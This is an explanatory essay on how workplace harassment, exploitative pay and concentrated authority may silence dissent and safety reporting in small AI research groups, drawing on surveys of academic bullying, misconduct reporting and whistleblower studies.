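# How workplace abuse of power suppresses dissent and safety reporting in AI research groups

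## Why safety depends on staff who object, and what can silence them

Organisations that build or study artificial intelligence rely on their staff to notice and report work that is wrong or dangerous. Abuse of power can stop staff from speaking up. In small AI research groups, the main worries are harassment, exploitative pay, and one person controlling jobs, credit and complaints. No known study directly measures how much these conditions reduce safety reporting in AI groups. The argument that they do rests on surveys of scientists, experiments on speaking up, economic studies of whistleblowing, and reported cases in AI, many of which the accused dispute.

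Outsiders see very little of how an AI system is developed. A published paper or safety report gives the final scores, but the person who ran the tests also knows how many runs the team threw away, whether test questions had leaked into the training data, and which failures nobody wrote up. Developers never release some systems to the public and use them only for their own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or how developers use them. In a 2024 open letter quoted by The Decoder, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of leading AI companies said that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about capabilities, safeguards and risks, with weak duties to share some of it with governments and no duty to share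 any with civil society.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed. This suggests that people who expose hidden wrongdoing are usually insiders, but the evidence is rough because the sample comes from lists of famous whistleblowers and the median organisation had about 38,000 employees. The study also doesn't show how often insiders kept quiet.

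*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives whistleblowers a role in exposing misconduct and systemic risks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the AI that companies use internally, discusses whistleblower channels as a way to catch threats that other kinds of disclosure miss. But whistleblowing is a fragile safeguard because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out, it works only if an insider recognises the issue, understands why a regulator would care, and accepts a risk to their career even where the law offers protection.

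### Terms

Dissent means telling colleagues or leaders that a plan, result or claim is wrong or unsafe. Safety reporting is narrower and means raising a concern about harm from the work with someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A researcher who tells a group meeting that a benchmark score looks inflated is dissenting. If she tells a board member that the group is about to release a model that failed its misuse tests, she is making a safety report.

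Whistleblowing overlaps with both. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defined it as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to someone who may be able to act. Some earlier writers had counted only disclosures to outsiders, but this definition included internal ones because bypassing a supervisor already challenges the organisation's authority structure. It left out suggestions for improvement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) observes that the risks the open letter's signatories feared were not yet illegal, so for AI the definition has to cover danger as well as wrongdoing.

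Silence means withholding a concern that one could voice. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, contrasts it with "upward voice", the voluntary communication of concerns, suggestions or news of problems to someone higher up. People with nothing to report are not silent in this sense, but an observer of a quiet meeting cannot easily tell them from people who are withholding concerns, so researchers mostly have to ask. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers admitted to keeping quiet at least once, though the question combined safety concerns with concerns about accuracy and capability.

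Retaliation is harm done to someone for reporting. Dismissal is the most obvious kind, but excluding someone from meetings or giving them a lukewarm reference also counts. Near and Miceli include attacks on the person's credibility as well.

Abusive supervision is sustained hostility from a superior, as perceived by the subordinate. It can be verbal or non-verbal but excludes physical contact. The usual questionnaire, summarised in QIC-WD's *Abusive Supervision*, asks how often a supervisor does things such as "Puts me down in front of others", so respondents never have to decide whether the behaviour amounts to abuse. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or disagreeing, without punishment. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, warns against confusing it with closeness.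 A close-knit team may be less willing to disagree, which matters for groups whose members are also friends.

Research on sexual harassment distinguishes three forms, which the National Academies' *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018), a report on US science, engineering and medicine, sets out:

- Gender harassment conveys hostility, exclusion or second-class status towards members of one gender, for example by telling a woman that she is not smart enough for science. It need have no sexual aim, and it is by far the most common form.
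- Unwanted sexual attention covers unwelcome advances, verbal or physical, up to and including assault.
- Sexual coercion makes favourable professional treatment depend on sexual activity. The perpetrator therefore usually controls something that the target needs.

### From noticing to action

Suppose a junior researcher finds that a published safety result disappears when she reruns the code. She could find this only because she had access to the code. A leader who controls access to code and data can prevent such a discovery without threatening anybody.

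An employee who notices a problem has to judge whether it is serious. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that observers of wrongdoing were more likely to report it when they had convincing evidence and when the wrongdoing was serious. AI safety concerns often lack convincing evidence, because the harm may lie in the future and the evidence may be a few odd outputs that a senior colleague can explain away. Months of ridicule from a supervisor probably make the problem harder to judge, since an employee treated this way learns to distrust her own reading of the evidence. Near and Miceli expected people with low self-esteem to report less, partly because they doubt that others would believe them.

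The next step is deciding whether to speak. Edmondson proposes two conditions for admitting one's own errors, and both apply well to this decision. The researcher must believe that her colleagues will not reject her and that the team can do something useful with what she tells them.

If she does speak, someone has to hear her and someone has to act. According to Near and Miceli, the organisation then decides whether to halt the activity and whether to punish the person who questioned it. Different people may make those two decisions in a large company, but in a group of eight the founder may make both, and the result she questioned may be the founder's own.

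Staff whose concerns are rebuffed may raise them again elsewhere. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report to an outside party, and more than 80% made their last report to one. AIWI, an initiative for AI whistleblowers, looked at six cases with named individuals and found that all had tried internal channels before going outside. The company changed something in every case. However, these cases became public, and nobody knows how many other concerns were dropped after the first conversation.

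### How the three pressures act

Harassment makes witnesses afraid as well as targets. Researchers use the term "ambient harassment" for the general level of harassment in a workplace, which can affect people who are not themselves targeted. We can only infer that this fear extends to raising safety concerns, but someone who has watched a superior humiliate a colleague over a personal matter may expect him to react badly to a technical objection too. No doubt some leaders who behave badly towards women or juniors still enjoy a fierce argument about results. But the National Academies cite a study of two groups of women in public-sector organisations, 833 and 1,425 people, in which sexual harassment often occurred alongside general disrespect. That pattern makes it less likely that leaders who harass staff still welcome technical dissent, though in a given group they might.

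Low pay adds to dependence, meaning how much a person would lose if the relationship with a superior ended: income, visa, housing, references, career. Badly paid staff lose less salary by leaving, but low pay makes it hard to save, and someone with no savings cannot spend four months looking for another post or pay a lawyer. A small salary can therefore make a person more dependent than a large one, though well-paid staff at large companies can also have a great deal of money at stake. Sayidali and colleagues describe a researcher who risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise his employer.

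Concentrated authority, in which one person controls hiring, pay, credit, references and the handling of complaints, leaves staff no way to complain about that person without going through them. It can also make staff feel too powerless to speak up. UNLEASH (2026), a personnel-management outlet, summarises research by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan as showing that powerlessness increased silence, while a listener who seemed open reduced it. So a founder with total control who sincerely wants criticism may well get it, but this depends on the founder's temperament, and staff have nowhere else to go if the founder stops listening.

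### What small AI groups have in common

Small AI research groups vary, so this description is a composite. A founder sets the agenda, chooses the staff and writes their references. The money comes from a few funders, who often know the founder and one another. Many researchers hold fellowships of a few months or posts on one-year grants, so a leader who wants someone gone can let the term run out, which leaves little trace of retaliation. Some foreign staff's right to stay in the country depends on their job. The job market is small and relies on personal recommendations. Colleagues may share a house or a circle of friends, and someone who complains can lose both. There is usually no HR department, so complaints go to the founder or to a board member the founder picked.

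The theory of whistleblowing suggests that most of this should discourage reporting. Near and Miceli predict that people will report more if they have other jobs open to them and friends or family to support them, and less if work in their field is scarce. They expect younger employees to report more readily than older ones because they have invested less in the organisation. They make an exception for ambitious juniors, whose progress a superior can block, and a research fellow hoping for a permanent post fits that description well.

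Small groups can also make it easier to object. Near and Miceli note that large organisations depend less on any one employee and that messages have further to travel in them. By the same reasoning, the only engineer who understands a small group's training code has real bargaining power and can raise a problem over lunch. A fellow on a three-month stay can also raise it over lunch, but lacks that bargaining power. Group size therefore seems a poor predictor of whether staff stay silent. How easily each person can be replaced and who hears complaints are probably better predictors.

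### A simple model of speaking up

A toy model helps to keep the pressures apart. Its numbers are invented, though the idea behind it follows the motivation theory that Near and Miceli used. A person speaks when

p × V > q × L

where p is the chance that someone heeds the concern, V the value to the speaker of that happening, q the chance of retaliation, and L the loss that retaliation would bring. Take p = 0.4, V = 10 and q = 0.5. The left side is 4. If L = 4, the right side is 2 and the person speaks. If L = 12, the right side is 6 and the person stays silent. The switch comes at L = 8. Both people have the same evidence and the same boss, and they differ only in what they stand to lose.

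Harassment raises q, the expected chance of retaliation, and dependence raises L. Concentrated authority can also raise q, but it lowers p too, and a low p is enough to silence somebody who has little to lose. If L is 4 again, cutting p from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces the left side to 1, below the 2 on the right. Protection from retaliation will not produce many reports if staff think nobody would act on them.

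Some evidence suggests that p matters more than q. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees, which Near and Miceli discuss, about 80% of respondents ranked effectiveness among their two most important motives for reporting, compared with about 40% for protection from retaliation. But federal staff may be a poor guide to AI researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that US whistleblower protections are generally stronger in the public sector, and people with secure jobs can more easily put results first. A value of 0.5 for q is plausible, since Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases, but those were famous cases, and the rate for ordinary complaints could be quite different.

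The model leaves out a lot. V has to include conscience, since at least 87% of the whistleblowers in the same sample appeared to act at least partly from moral motives. The single inequality also treats speaking and silence as opposites, but they may not be, since a researcher can offer ideas at every meeting and still withhold the one concern she is afraid to raise. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, a meta-analysis, found only a weak negative correlation between the two, about −0.15. Believing that one can make a difference was associated mainly with speaking more, and psychological safety mainly with withholding less.

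Often several people know about a problem, and only one of them needs to report it. If each of n witnesses speaks up with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With five witnesses, that chance is 92% if s = 0.4 but 41% if s = 0.1. At that same lower probability, two witnesses, as a small group might have, give a 19% chance.

Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because colleagues work under the same leader and watch what happens to one another, so they do not decide independently. Edmondson expects beliefs about safety to converge within a team for this reason, and her earlier research shows how much teams in the same hospital can differ. A nurse in one team said that staff were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake, while a nurse in another said, "You get put on trial!"

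Shared beliefs of that sort can make it less likely that anyone speaks up, even if average willingness stays the same. Suppose half of all groups are open, with s = 0.7 for every member, and half are fearful, with s = 0.1. Average willingness is still 0.4, but the chance that at least one of five witnesses speaks up is now 99.8% in the open groups and 41% in the fearful ones, or about 70% overall instead of 92%. In the extreme case, where everyone waits for somebody else to go first, having five witnesses makes it little more likely that someone speaks up than having one. A chilling effect is a fall in speaking up among people who saw or heard what happened to someone else. It works in the same way, because punishing one person lowers s for all the others at once.

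## Surveys of harassment and bullying in science

Surveys of scientists and students suggest that harassment and bullying are common in research and that most people who experience them never complain formally. Their exact prevalence is uncertain because estimates depend on how researchers word the question and find respondents. Almost all of the evidence comes from universities.

### How common sexual harassment is

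The National Academies concluded in 2018 that more than half of women faculty and staff at universities, and 20% to 50% of women students, encounter sexually harassing conduct. The figure for faculty and staff comes largely from a meta-analysis by Ilies and colleagues (2003), which pooled 55 surveys with more than 86,000 respondents. All the surveys used probability samples, which select people at random instead of relying on volunteers. In universities, 58% of women had experienced such conduct, compared with 69% in the military, 46% in the private sector and 43% in government.

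Estimates of sexual harassment depend heavily on how the question is worded. When surveys asked women whether they had experienced "sexual harassment", 24% said yes, but the figure was 58% when surveys listed specific behaviours and researchers decided which counted as harassment. Ilies and colleagues found that neither the type of workplace nor the method of sampling explained the gap. Many women do not use the term for sexist put-downs, which are the most common form of harassment. The higher figure probably includes trivial incidents, since some of the listed behaviours may not have bothered anyone. But the National Academies cite evidence that harassment has similar psychological and professional effects whether or not the woman calls it that.

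The University of Texas System and Penn State surveyed their students with the same questionnaire, which asked about specific behaviours. In the University of Texas System, about 20% of women studying science, more than a quarter of those in engineering and over 40% of those in medicine had experienced harassment from faculty or staff. At Penn State the figures were 33% for undergraduates, 43% for graduate students and 50% for medical students. Only 27% of the Penn State undergraduates who received the questionnaire answered it (2,945 of 11,023), so self-selection is possible even in a survey that starts from a proper list of students.

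Harassment comes more often from peers than from superiors, partly because most people have more peers than bosses. Rosenthal, Smidt and Freyd (2016) surveyed 525 graduate students and found that 38% of women had experienced harassment from faculty or staff and 58% from other students. Most of it was sexist or offensive language, and fewer than 4% of incidents involved a bribe or threat. When the harasser is a colleague, the leader decides whether to act, and staff will notice what the leader decides.

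Clancy and colleagues (2014) found that women at scientific field sites experienced harassment mainly from people senior to them, and that 90% of the women affected were trainees or employees at the time. Their sample grew by word of mouth, so its overall rates of harassment are unreliable. Still, a small AI group whose members live and work together may have more in common with a remote camp run by one senior scientist than with a university department.

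### Conditions that predict harassment

The best predictor of harassment in an organisation is whether its members think it tolerates harassment. The National Academies take this finding from Willness, Steel and Lee (2007), a meta-analysis of 41 studies with nearly 70,000 respondents. Researchers measure perceived tolerance by asking whether complaining is risky, whether offenders go unpunished and whether anyone would take a complaint seriously. The first and third questions correspond to two terms in the simple model of speaking up, the chance of retaliation and the chance that someone heeds the concern. Almost by definition, then, people in a workplace that scores badly see little point in complaining about harassment.

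Most of this evidence is correlational, and cause and effect could run in either direction. A woman whose manager harasses her will probably conclude that her employer tolerates harassment, whatever she thought before. Experiments suggest that tolerance also causes harassment. Pryor, LaVite and Stoller (1993) studied college men who had said they would be willing to coerce someone sexually. These men were more likely to exploit a female trainee if they had seen an authority figure behave that way.

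Male-dominated workplaces also have more harassment. In a study of women employed by US federal courts, Kabat-Farr and Cortina (2014) found that those who worked almost entirely with men were 1.68 times more likely to experience gender harassment than those in gender-balanced groups.

The evidence on hierarchy is weaker. The National Academies point to the military, where rank matters most and rates are highest. But the military is also heavily male, as are many university departments, so comparing sectors cannot separate the two causes. The National Academies also argue that when a scientist's fame brings in research money, students and employees are more likely to feel that revealing harassment would damage their own careers. This argument concerns silence more than how often harassment happens. In interviews commissioned for the report, women faculty described universities that ignored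 or played down the behaviour of "superstars". A founder whose name attracts an AI group's funding is in much the same position, though a university scientist has a dean above them and a founder may have no equivalent.

### Bullying by academic superiors

Sexual harassment is only one kind of abuse, and many complaints about research groups concern supervisors who threaten or humiliate people of either sex. In *STEM the bullying*, Moss and Mahmoudi (2021) surveyed 2,006 people around the world, mostly in academic science, between November 2019 and July 2021. They defined academic bullying as sustained hostile behaviour from an academic superior, with examples ranging from ridicule to false references and threats to cancel a visa. Respondents who said they had experienced it completed the standard abusive supervision questionnaire and a checklist of ten behaviours specific to research.

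About 1,130 targets completed the checklist. Among them, 52.1% said the perpetrator had cancelled their position or threatened to, 48.0% had received a bad or unfair recommendation, and 43.1% had lost funding or been threatened with its loss. Only 8.9% reported a visa cancellation or the threat of one, but most respondents had no visa. Among targets from abroad who worked in US science and engineering, 32% reported one or the other. In addition, 41.0% of all targets reported breaches of authorship rules, and 33.6% said their superior had kept them in the lab longer than necessary.

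The checklist shows what dependence means in practice. A principal investigator (PI), the senior scientist who holds the grant and runs the group, can often carry out most of these threats without anyone else's approval. Of the targets, 56.2% named a PI as the perpetrator. Graduate students made up 41% of targets and postdoctoral researchers 28%.

Moss and Mahmoudi also asked targets how they had responded to the bullying. They counted 64% as having avoided reporting or confrontation, made up of 27% who had not reported the bullying and 37% who had turned to family or friends for support. Only 29% had reported the abuse to their institution. Fear of retaliation was the main reason for staying quiet, given by 61%.

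Of those who did report, 58% called the outcome "unfair and biased", 8% called it fair and unbiased, and 34% chose "other". Of 388 written accounts that mentioned an outcome, 41% described nothing happening, 34% described retaliation and 13% described support from the institution. One target wrote that a committee had upheld the allegations and then asked the target to keep working for the same supervisor. Another wrote that an ombudsperson had told them nothing could be done because the bullying was not gender-based.

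The survey did not ask the supervisors or the institutions for their accounts, and a person who loses a complaint may call a fair procedure unfair. Both researchers disclose that they are directors of the Academic Parity Movement, a non-profit organisation that works against academic bullying. The accounts may still be accurate, but the 58% figure does not measure how often universities mishandle complaints.

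Witnesses behaved much as targets did. Of those who had seen someone else being bullied, 59.5% offered support to the target and 11% reported the bullying to the institution. Fear of retaliation was about as common among witnesses (62.4%) as among targets, even though nobody had yet threatened the witnesses. This is consistent with a chilling effect, although the survey did not ask whether witnesses spoke up less than before.

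### Why 84% is not a prevalence rate

The survey's most quoted result, that 84% of respondents had experienced bullying, is very weak evidence of how many scientists experience it. Moss and Mahmoudi recruited through advertisements in *Science* and *Nature* and through the American Chemical Society, and advertisements for a survey on bullying mostly attract people who have something to say about it. They acknowledge this, and note that studies of academia more typically find 25–33%, and studies of other workplaces 10–14%.

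A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Let b be the true share of scientists who have experienced bullying, and suppose they are k times as likely as other scientists to fill in the questionnaire. Their share among the respondents is then

kb / (kb + 1 − b)

If b is 0.3 and k is 12, this comes to 3.6 / 4.3, or 84%. An ordinary rate of 30% would therefore produce the published figure if scientists who had experienced bullying were twelve times as likely to respond. That is quite plausible, since few people with a pleasant supervisor would spend time on such a survey. *The challenges and mental health issues of academic trainees*, a 2020 review, summarises a study by Yamada and colleagues in which 21% of Canadian graduate students reported bullying by a supervisor, though very few said that it happened often. If the true rate were 21%, k would need to be about 20.

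Later writers have omitted the warning. *Empowering bystanders*, a 2026 paper, cites the 84% figure as evidence that academic bullying is "widely prevalent". It also describes the respondents as graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, but these groups made up less than half of the sample.

Self-selection can distort the other figures too, and the direction isn't obvious. People whose complaints went badly may be more eager to take part, which would raise the share of unfair outcomes. The most frightened may avoid even an anonymous questionnaire, which would lower the share who feared retaliation. The checklist is safer to use. It shows that hundreds of researchers say a superior threatened their job or funding, though not what fraction of all researchers they are.

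The largest European survey, UniSAFE, reached over 42,000 people at 43 universities and research organisations. Hodgins, Ballantine and Mannix McNamara (2026) report in *The Master's Tools* that 73.7% had experienced some form of gender-based violence since joining their institution. This very broad category consists mostly of psychological violence, which 70.3% reported, while 1.2% reported sexual violence. Hodgins and colleagues give 35.5% for sexual harassment, but another recent account of the same survey gives 31%, so the figure is best stated as about a third. The survey's size keeps chance error small but does not correct for self-selection.

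Hodgins and colleagues also report national studies in Ireland, which found that 28% of university staff had experienced bullying in the past three years when researchers used a list of behaviours, and 33.5% when people applied the label themselves. Together with the Canadian study, this suggests that between a fifth and a third of people in universities would report bullying over a few years, which is high enough to matter even without the 84% figure.

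### How many people complain, and why the rest do not

Rates of formal complaint are low in every survey, though they vary with the group and with the kind of abuse.

| Source | People affected | Made a formal report |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies, citing Rosenthal and colleagues | Graduate students, sexual harassment | 6.4% |
| National Academies, citing a 2016 government survey | US federal employees, sexual harassment | about 11% |
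| Hodgins and colleagues, citing a review | People in higher education, bullying | 16% |
| Moss and Mahmoudi | Mostly academic scientists, bullying by a superior | 29% |

The rate in the last row is probably higher because the cases were more serious. The surveys of sexual harassment count everyone who heard a few sexist remarks, which few people would file a complaint about. Moss and Mahmoudi counted only sustained hostility, and their advertisements probably attracted people with the worst cases.

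Because reporting rates are low, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a leader has behaved well. If a leader has harassed five people and each independently has a 6% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports is 73% (0.94^5). If each has a 29% chance of reporting, the chance that nobody does is still 18%. A chilling effect would make silence even more likely.

Two studies from 2026 asked in more detail why people keep quiet. Vogt, Förstel and Drossard (2026), in *Sexual harassment at medical schools*, surveyed 5,681 medical students across Germany. Some 44.2% had experienced sexual harassment during their training, and 12.7% of those affected had reported it. Students who had not reported could choose several reasons:

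- 71.7% were unsure how to classify what had happened.
- 61.8% expected that a report would have no consequences.
- 48.5% found the procedures unclear.
- 43.6% feared repercussions for themselves.
- 41.3% mentioned emotional distress.

Students therefore cited futility more often than fear as a reason for not reporting, as did US federal employees in the 1981 survey. Students who had suffered high distress were about 3.5 times as likely to report as those who had suffered less. Reporting did not differ detectably between faculties with and without an online or anonymous channel. The sample covers about 6% of German medical students and overrepresents women (77.8%, against 64.6% nationally), so the 44.2% figure may be too high. This problem affects the ranking of reasons less, because the ranking compares answers from the same people.

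*Promoting a social equity approach to sexual harassment prevention across higher education* (Vives-Cases, Berbegal-Bernabeu and colleagues, 2026) reports on Uni4Equity, a project that surveyed more than 7,500 people at six European universities and interviewed 89 others who knew the institutions well. The most common barrier to reporting was again doubt about whether the incident was serious enough, named by 54.7% of women and 42.7% of men. Far fewer named retaliation by the aggressor (12.4% of women and 5.9% of men), and staff mentioned it more often than students (13.5% against 9.8%). One interviewee described a boss who left the reports unread in a drawer.

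Fear of retaliation ranges from about 12% to 61% across these surveys. Part of the spread comes from the format of the questions, because Moss and Mahmoudi asked for the main reason and Vogt and colleagues let students tick several. Part may also reflect real differences in how much victims depend on the person mistreating them. A doctoral student bullied by her supervisor depends on that one person for years, while a medical student moves between departments and may never see a particular doctor again. In the Uni4Equity survey, the harasser could be anyone at the university. Fear was highest in the survey that asked only about superiors, which is what we would expect if fear rises with dependence. But the surveys also differ in country, kind of abuse and recruitment, so the comparison can only suggest such a link.

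Some of the fear of retaliation is well founded. The National Academies cite a survey of 1,167 federal employees in which lower-ranking employees experienced more retaliation after speaking out about mistreatment. They also quote a hospital trainee who said her grades fell right after she reported harassment to the doctor in charge of her site.

People are poor at predicting how they will act. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) found that women who imagined a job interviewer asking them sexist questions thought they would get angry, confront him or complain. Women who were asked such questions in what they believed was a real interview became fearful, and did not confront him or complain. An AI group that asks its staff whether they would speak up is therefore likely to overestimate how many would.

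### Mixed results on sex and rank

Most people who commit sexual harassment are men. In the survey of graduate students by Rosenthal and colleagues, 86% of the women who had been sexually harassed by faculty or staff said the harasser was male. The imbalance is smaller for bullying, where about 63% of targets in Moss and Mahmoudi's survey named a man, roughly what one would expect from the share of men in these fields. Targets of female superiors reported slightly more frequent abuse, averaging 3.32 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.20 for targets of male superiors.

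The results for targets are also hard to interpret. Women were more likely than men to say that they had experienced bullying (87% against 78%), but among those who said so, men and women reported hostile behaviour equally often. Men more often reported threats to their funding (48% against 41%) and to their visas (12% against 7.6%). Moss and Mahmoudi suggest that women may have a lower threshold for calling behaviour bullying. Self-selection is another possible explanation, since men may answer such a survey only when their treatment was severe.

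The survey's findings on rank are weaker than they look. Its definition of bullying mentioned only superiors, so perpetrators outranked their targets by definition. The largest share of bullying came from the highest-ranked universities, but this may only mean that many respondents worked at them, since people who had neither experienced nor witnessed bullying skipped the question about their university's rank. The result would also fit the theory that famous labs can treat people badly because they always have more applicants.

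### Computer science and AI

No known large survey covers harassment or bullying in computer science or machine learning separately. Mathematics and computational sciences were among the smaller fields in Moss and Mahmoudi's sample, each of which supplied 1.9% to 3.4% of respondents, or roughly 40 to 70 people. That is too few to conclude much from, even without the recruitment problems.

The blog post *patterns of academic bullying and harassment* summarises a follow-up analysis that compared targets in the applied, natural and social sciences. Four of the ten behaviours on the checklist differed significantly between the three groups. Ten tests would produce about 0.5 false positives on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all four differences. They could still come from who answered the advertisements in each field. If the differences are real, the percentages may not apply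 directly to AI.

Computer science is mostly male, which is one of the known risk factors for harassment. Men earned 82% of US bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2013, according to the National Academies, about the same share as in physics and engineering. Astronomy may be a better comparison than medicine because it is a technical field where many people know one another. Clancy and colleagues (2017) surveyed 474 astronomers and planetary scientists and found that 30% of women and 2% of men had felt unsafe at work because of their gender. Those respondents also volunteered, so the gap between women and men is more informative than either percentage.

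A survey of AI researchers would help, but other methods would still be needed to find out what happens inside one small group. The National Academies recommend focus groups and exit interviews for small units, because a questionnaire needs more people to yield meaningful data. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a group of eight, where the leader can probably guess who wrote what.

### Silence about abuse and silence about the work

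These surveys asked how superiors and colleagues treat people, but not whether respondents had kept quiet about an error, an inflated claim or a danger they noticed in the work. The closest items are on Moss and Mahmoudi's checklist, where 36.5% of targets said that a superior had used their data in papers or patents without acknowledgement. But that complaint is about credit and does not indicate that anything was wrong with the results.

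People who are afraid to complain about abuse may also be afraid to raise objections about the work, since complaints and objections often go to the same person, who can punish either by withholding a reference. However, the surveys' figures for fear of reporting harassment cannot be assumed to apply to scientific objections, because disagreement about results is a normal part of science, while a harassment complaint accuses someone of misconduct.

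Harassment can also reduce scrutiny by driving people away from the work, even if no one is afraid to disagree. In the interviews for the National Academies, one woman left an important committee to avoid its chair, and another gave up a major research project after her mentor raped her. A quarter of the written accounts of outcomes in Moss and Mahmoudi's survey came from people who had left their lab, their institution or their field. Someone who has left a project can no longer check its results, and her replacement may not know about problems she had begun to suspect.

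Researchers could test the link fairly easily by asking the same people how their supervisor treats them and what they did the last time they doubted a result, but the field has focused on other questions. *Workplace Bullying and Harassment in Higher Education Institutions*, a review of 140 publications from 2003 to 2023, found 42 that measured prevalence and one that included an intervention. Surveys about reporting research misconduct are more relevant, but they have mostly left out how supervisors treat their staff.

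## Who reports bad research, and who stays silent

Senior researchers with permanent jobs seem to report misconduct more often than their juniors, and more often see something change as a result. It is less clear whether abusive leaders cause the juniors' silence, and the largest surveys find only weak links between supervision and bad research.

### Rank and contract

In 2017, Horbach, Breit and colleagues surveyed academic staff at eight European universities for *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct* (2020). Of the 1,126 respondents, 194 described a case of misconduct they had seen or heard about and what they did next. Reporting meant telling someone whose job was to handle such cases, so confiding in a colleague did not count.

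| Rank | Reported the case | Told a supervisor | Talked to colleagues | Saw constructive change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 67% | 26% | 7% | 34% |
| Associate and assistant professors | 37% | 27% | 11% | 23% |
| Postdocs | 35% | 4% | 35% | 22% |
| PhD students and teaching assistants | 39% | 12% | 29% | 17% |

Full professors reported more often than everyone else, while associate professors reported no more often than PhD students. Contract type made a similar difference, with permanent staff reporting 59% of cases and temporary staff 31%. Temporary staff also more often saw no change afterwards (55% against 38%). Men and women differed little.

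Horbach and colleagues give no significance levels and do not claim that their percentages hold for researchers in general. They wanted to develop hypotheses for others to test, their sample was small, and the universities differed a lot. Only about 24 postdocs described a case, so the 4% who told a supervisor is one person. The 28-point gap between contracts is less likely to be due to chance, because the groups had roughly 107 and 87 people. Self-selection is a bigger concern than chance, because fewer than one in 100 of the eight universities' 20,815 academic staff described a case, and professors made up 32% of those who did but only 12% of all staff.

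Rank, age and contract type also overlap. Professors tend to be older and to have permanent posts, while most PhD students and postdocs are on temporary contracts, and the sample is too small to separate the three. Professors may also witness different cases from junior researchers, and a student who reports a professor for plagiarism risks far more than a professor who reports a student. Horbach and colleagues did not compare cases by the rank of the accused, so this difference could explain part of the gap.

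People were more willing to report clear violations. They reported 11 of 13 cases of fabrication and 63% of 60 cases of plagiarism, but only 9 of 28 cases of cherry-picking, in which researchers publish just the results that suit them. The paper's conclusion lists fabrication among the less reported practices, which contradicts its own figures. One PhD student stayed silent about a colleague who kept running unjustified analyses until one gave a significant result, because no rule forbade it. An inflated benchmark score or a selective account of safety tests is more like cherry-picking than fabrication, so AI staff may be reluctant to report it even if nobody has threatened them.

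### What the witnesses described

Many juniors said they feared for their careers or expected management to do nothing. Others thought the person responsible was too powerful to challenge. Dependence on senior colleagues can last well beyond the early years of a career. A woman in her sixties on a temporary contract did nothing because she was "completely dependent" on the head of department, who was an author of the paper in question.

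A permanent post does not always help either. A life scientist with more than 16 years' experience described preparing for a public event with a more senior professor, who wanted to claim that a tool their team had developed was effective. The team had no evidence that it worked, and a small feasibility study had raised concerns about its effect. A few days before the event, the professor called her into a teleconference with the sponsor, and both pressed her to let the claim stand. When she began to explain the team's concerns, the professor muted the call and told her not to tell the sponsor. She felt she had to withdraw. We have only her account, but if it is accurate, the professor alone was able to keep the sponsor from hearing a warning it needed.

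One PhD student told an ombudsperson that her supervisor had taken undeserved authorship. She also described personal criticism, yelling after working hours and pressure to commit misconduct. She felt she wasn't believed because she was junior. Little happened, and she has not reported any misconduct since.

Fear of retaliation may sometimes be exaggerated. In the sample, 7% of permanent staff and no temporary researchers described a harmful outcome from reporting. Horbach and colleagues conclude that the feared consequences hardly ever occur. However, the people who expected the worst had good reason to stay silent, so we don't know what would have happened if they had reported.

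### What happened to people who spoke up

In *Beyond misconduct*, von Ungern-Sternberg and Becke-Jakob (2025) describe messages they received after publishing an account of editorial misconduct over authorship. Colleagues in many countries wrote to them about similar experiences. Many of the people accused in these messages were senior academics with influence over departments, societies and journals, and some were named in independent reports from different countries. Most correspondents had kept quiet. The few who had spoken up all described either disbelief or severe repercussions, which sometimes extended to their teams and families. The correspondents selected themselves and the article gives no counts, so the messages cannot show how often speaking up ends badly. The article also does not include replies from the accused.

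In *Investigating Moral Distress in Clinical Research Professionals*, Bosack, Bourne and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results. They interviewed ten people who recruit patients and run studies under a principal investigator (PI). All ten had volunteered to be interviewed because they had felt unable to do what they thought was right. One said of a PI who got angry at feedback that "we can't voice anything to this person".

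Another interviewee timed a PI's full physical and neurological examination at one minute. The interviewee was convinced that nobody would act on a complaint, and so began questioning patients before each examination to catch what the PI might miss. This may have protected the patients, but the PI kept signing for full examinations that had not taken place. When staff quietly make up for a superior's failings, they can make a study look sounder than it is.

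Speaking out helped in most of the cases that Bosack and colleagues heard about, either because the PI responded or because an oversight body stepped in. Some staff found it easier to speak out after talking to colleagues who shared their concern. But study leaders ignored one interviewee. Another tried to point the study's monitors towards suspect records and faced retribution from the PI. That interviewee had a mortgage and "couldn't afford to get fired". The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from their small, self-selected sample how common such experiences are.

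### How abuse can produce bad research

A hostile leader can hide bad work by making people afraid to expose it, but fear can also lead people to produce bad work. *ORI Research Misconduct Handouts*, from the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, reprints statements from people who admitted misconduct. One had been scared to approach a PI who "used to scream & yell" when experiments did not go as planned. Another wanted to make the PI proud but was terrified of failing, and fabricated a piece of data. A third had applied for a green card and felt pressure to produce good publications.

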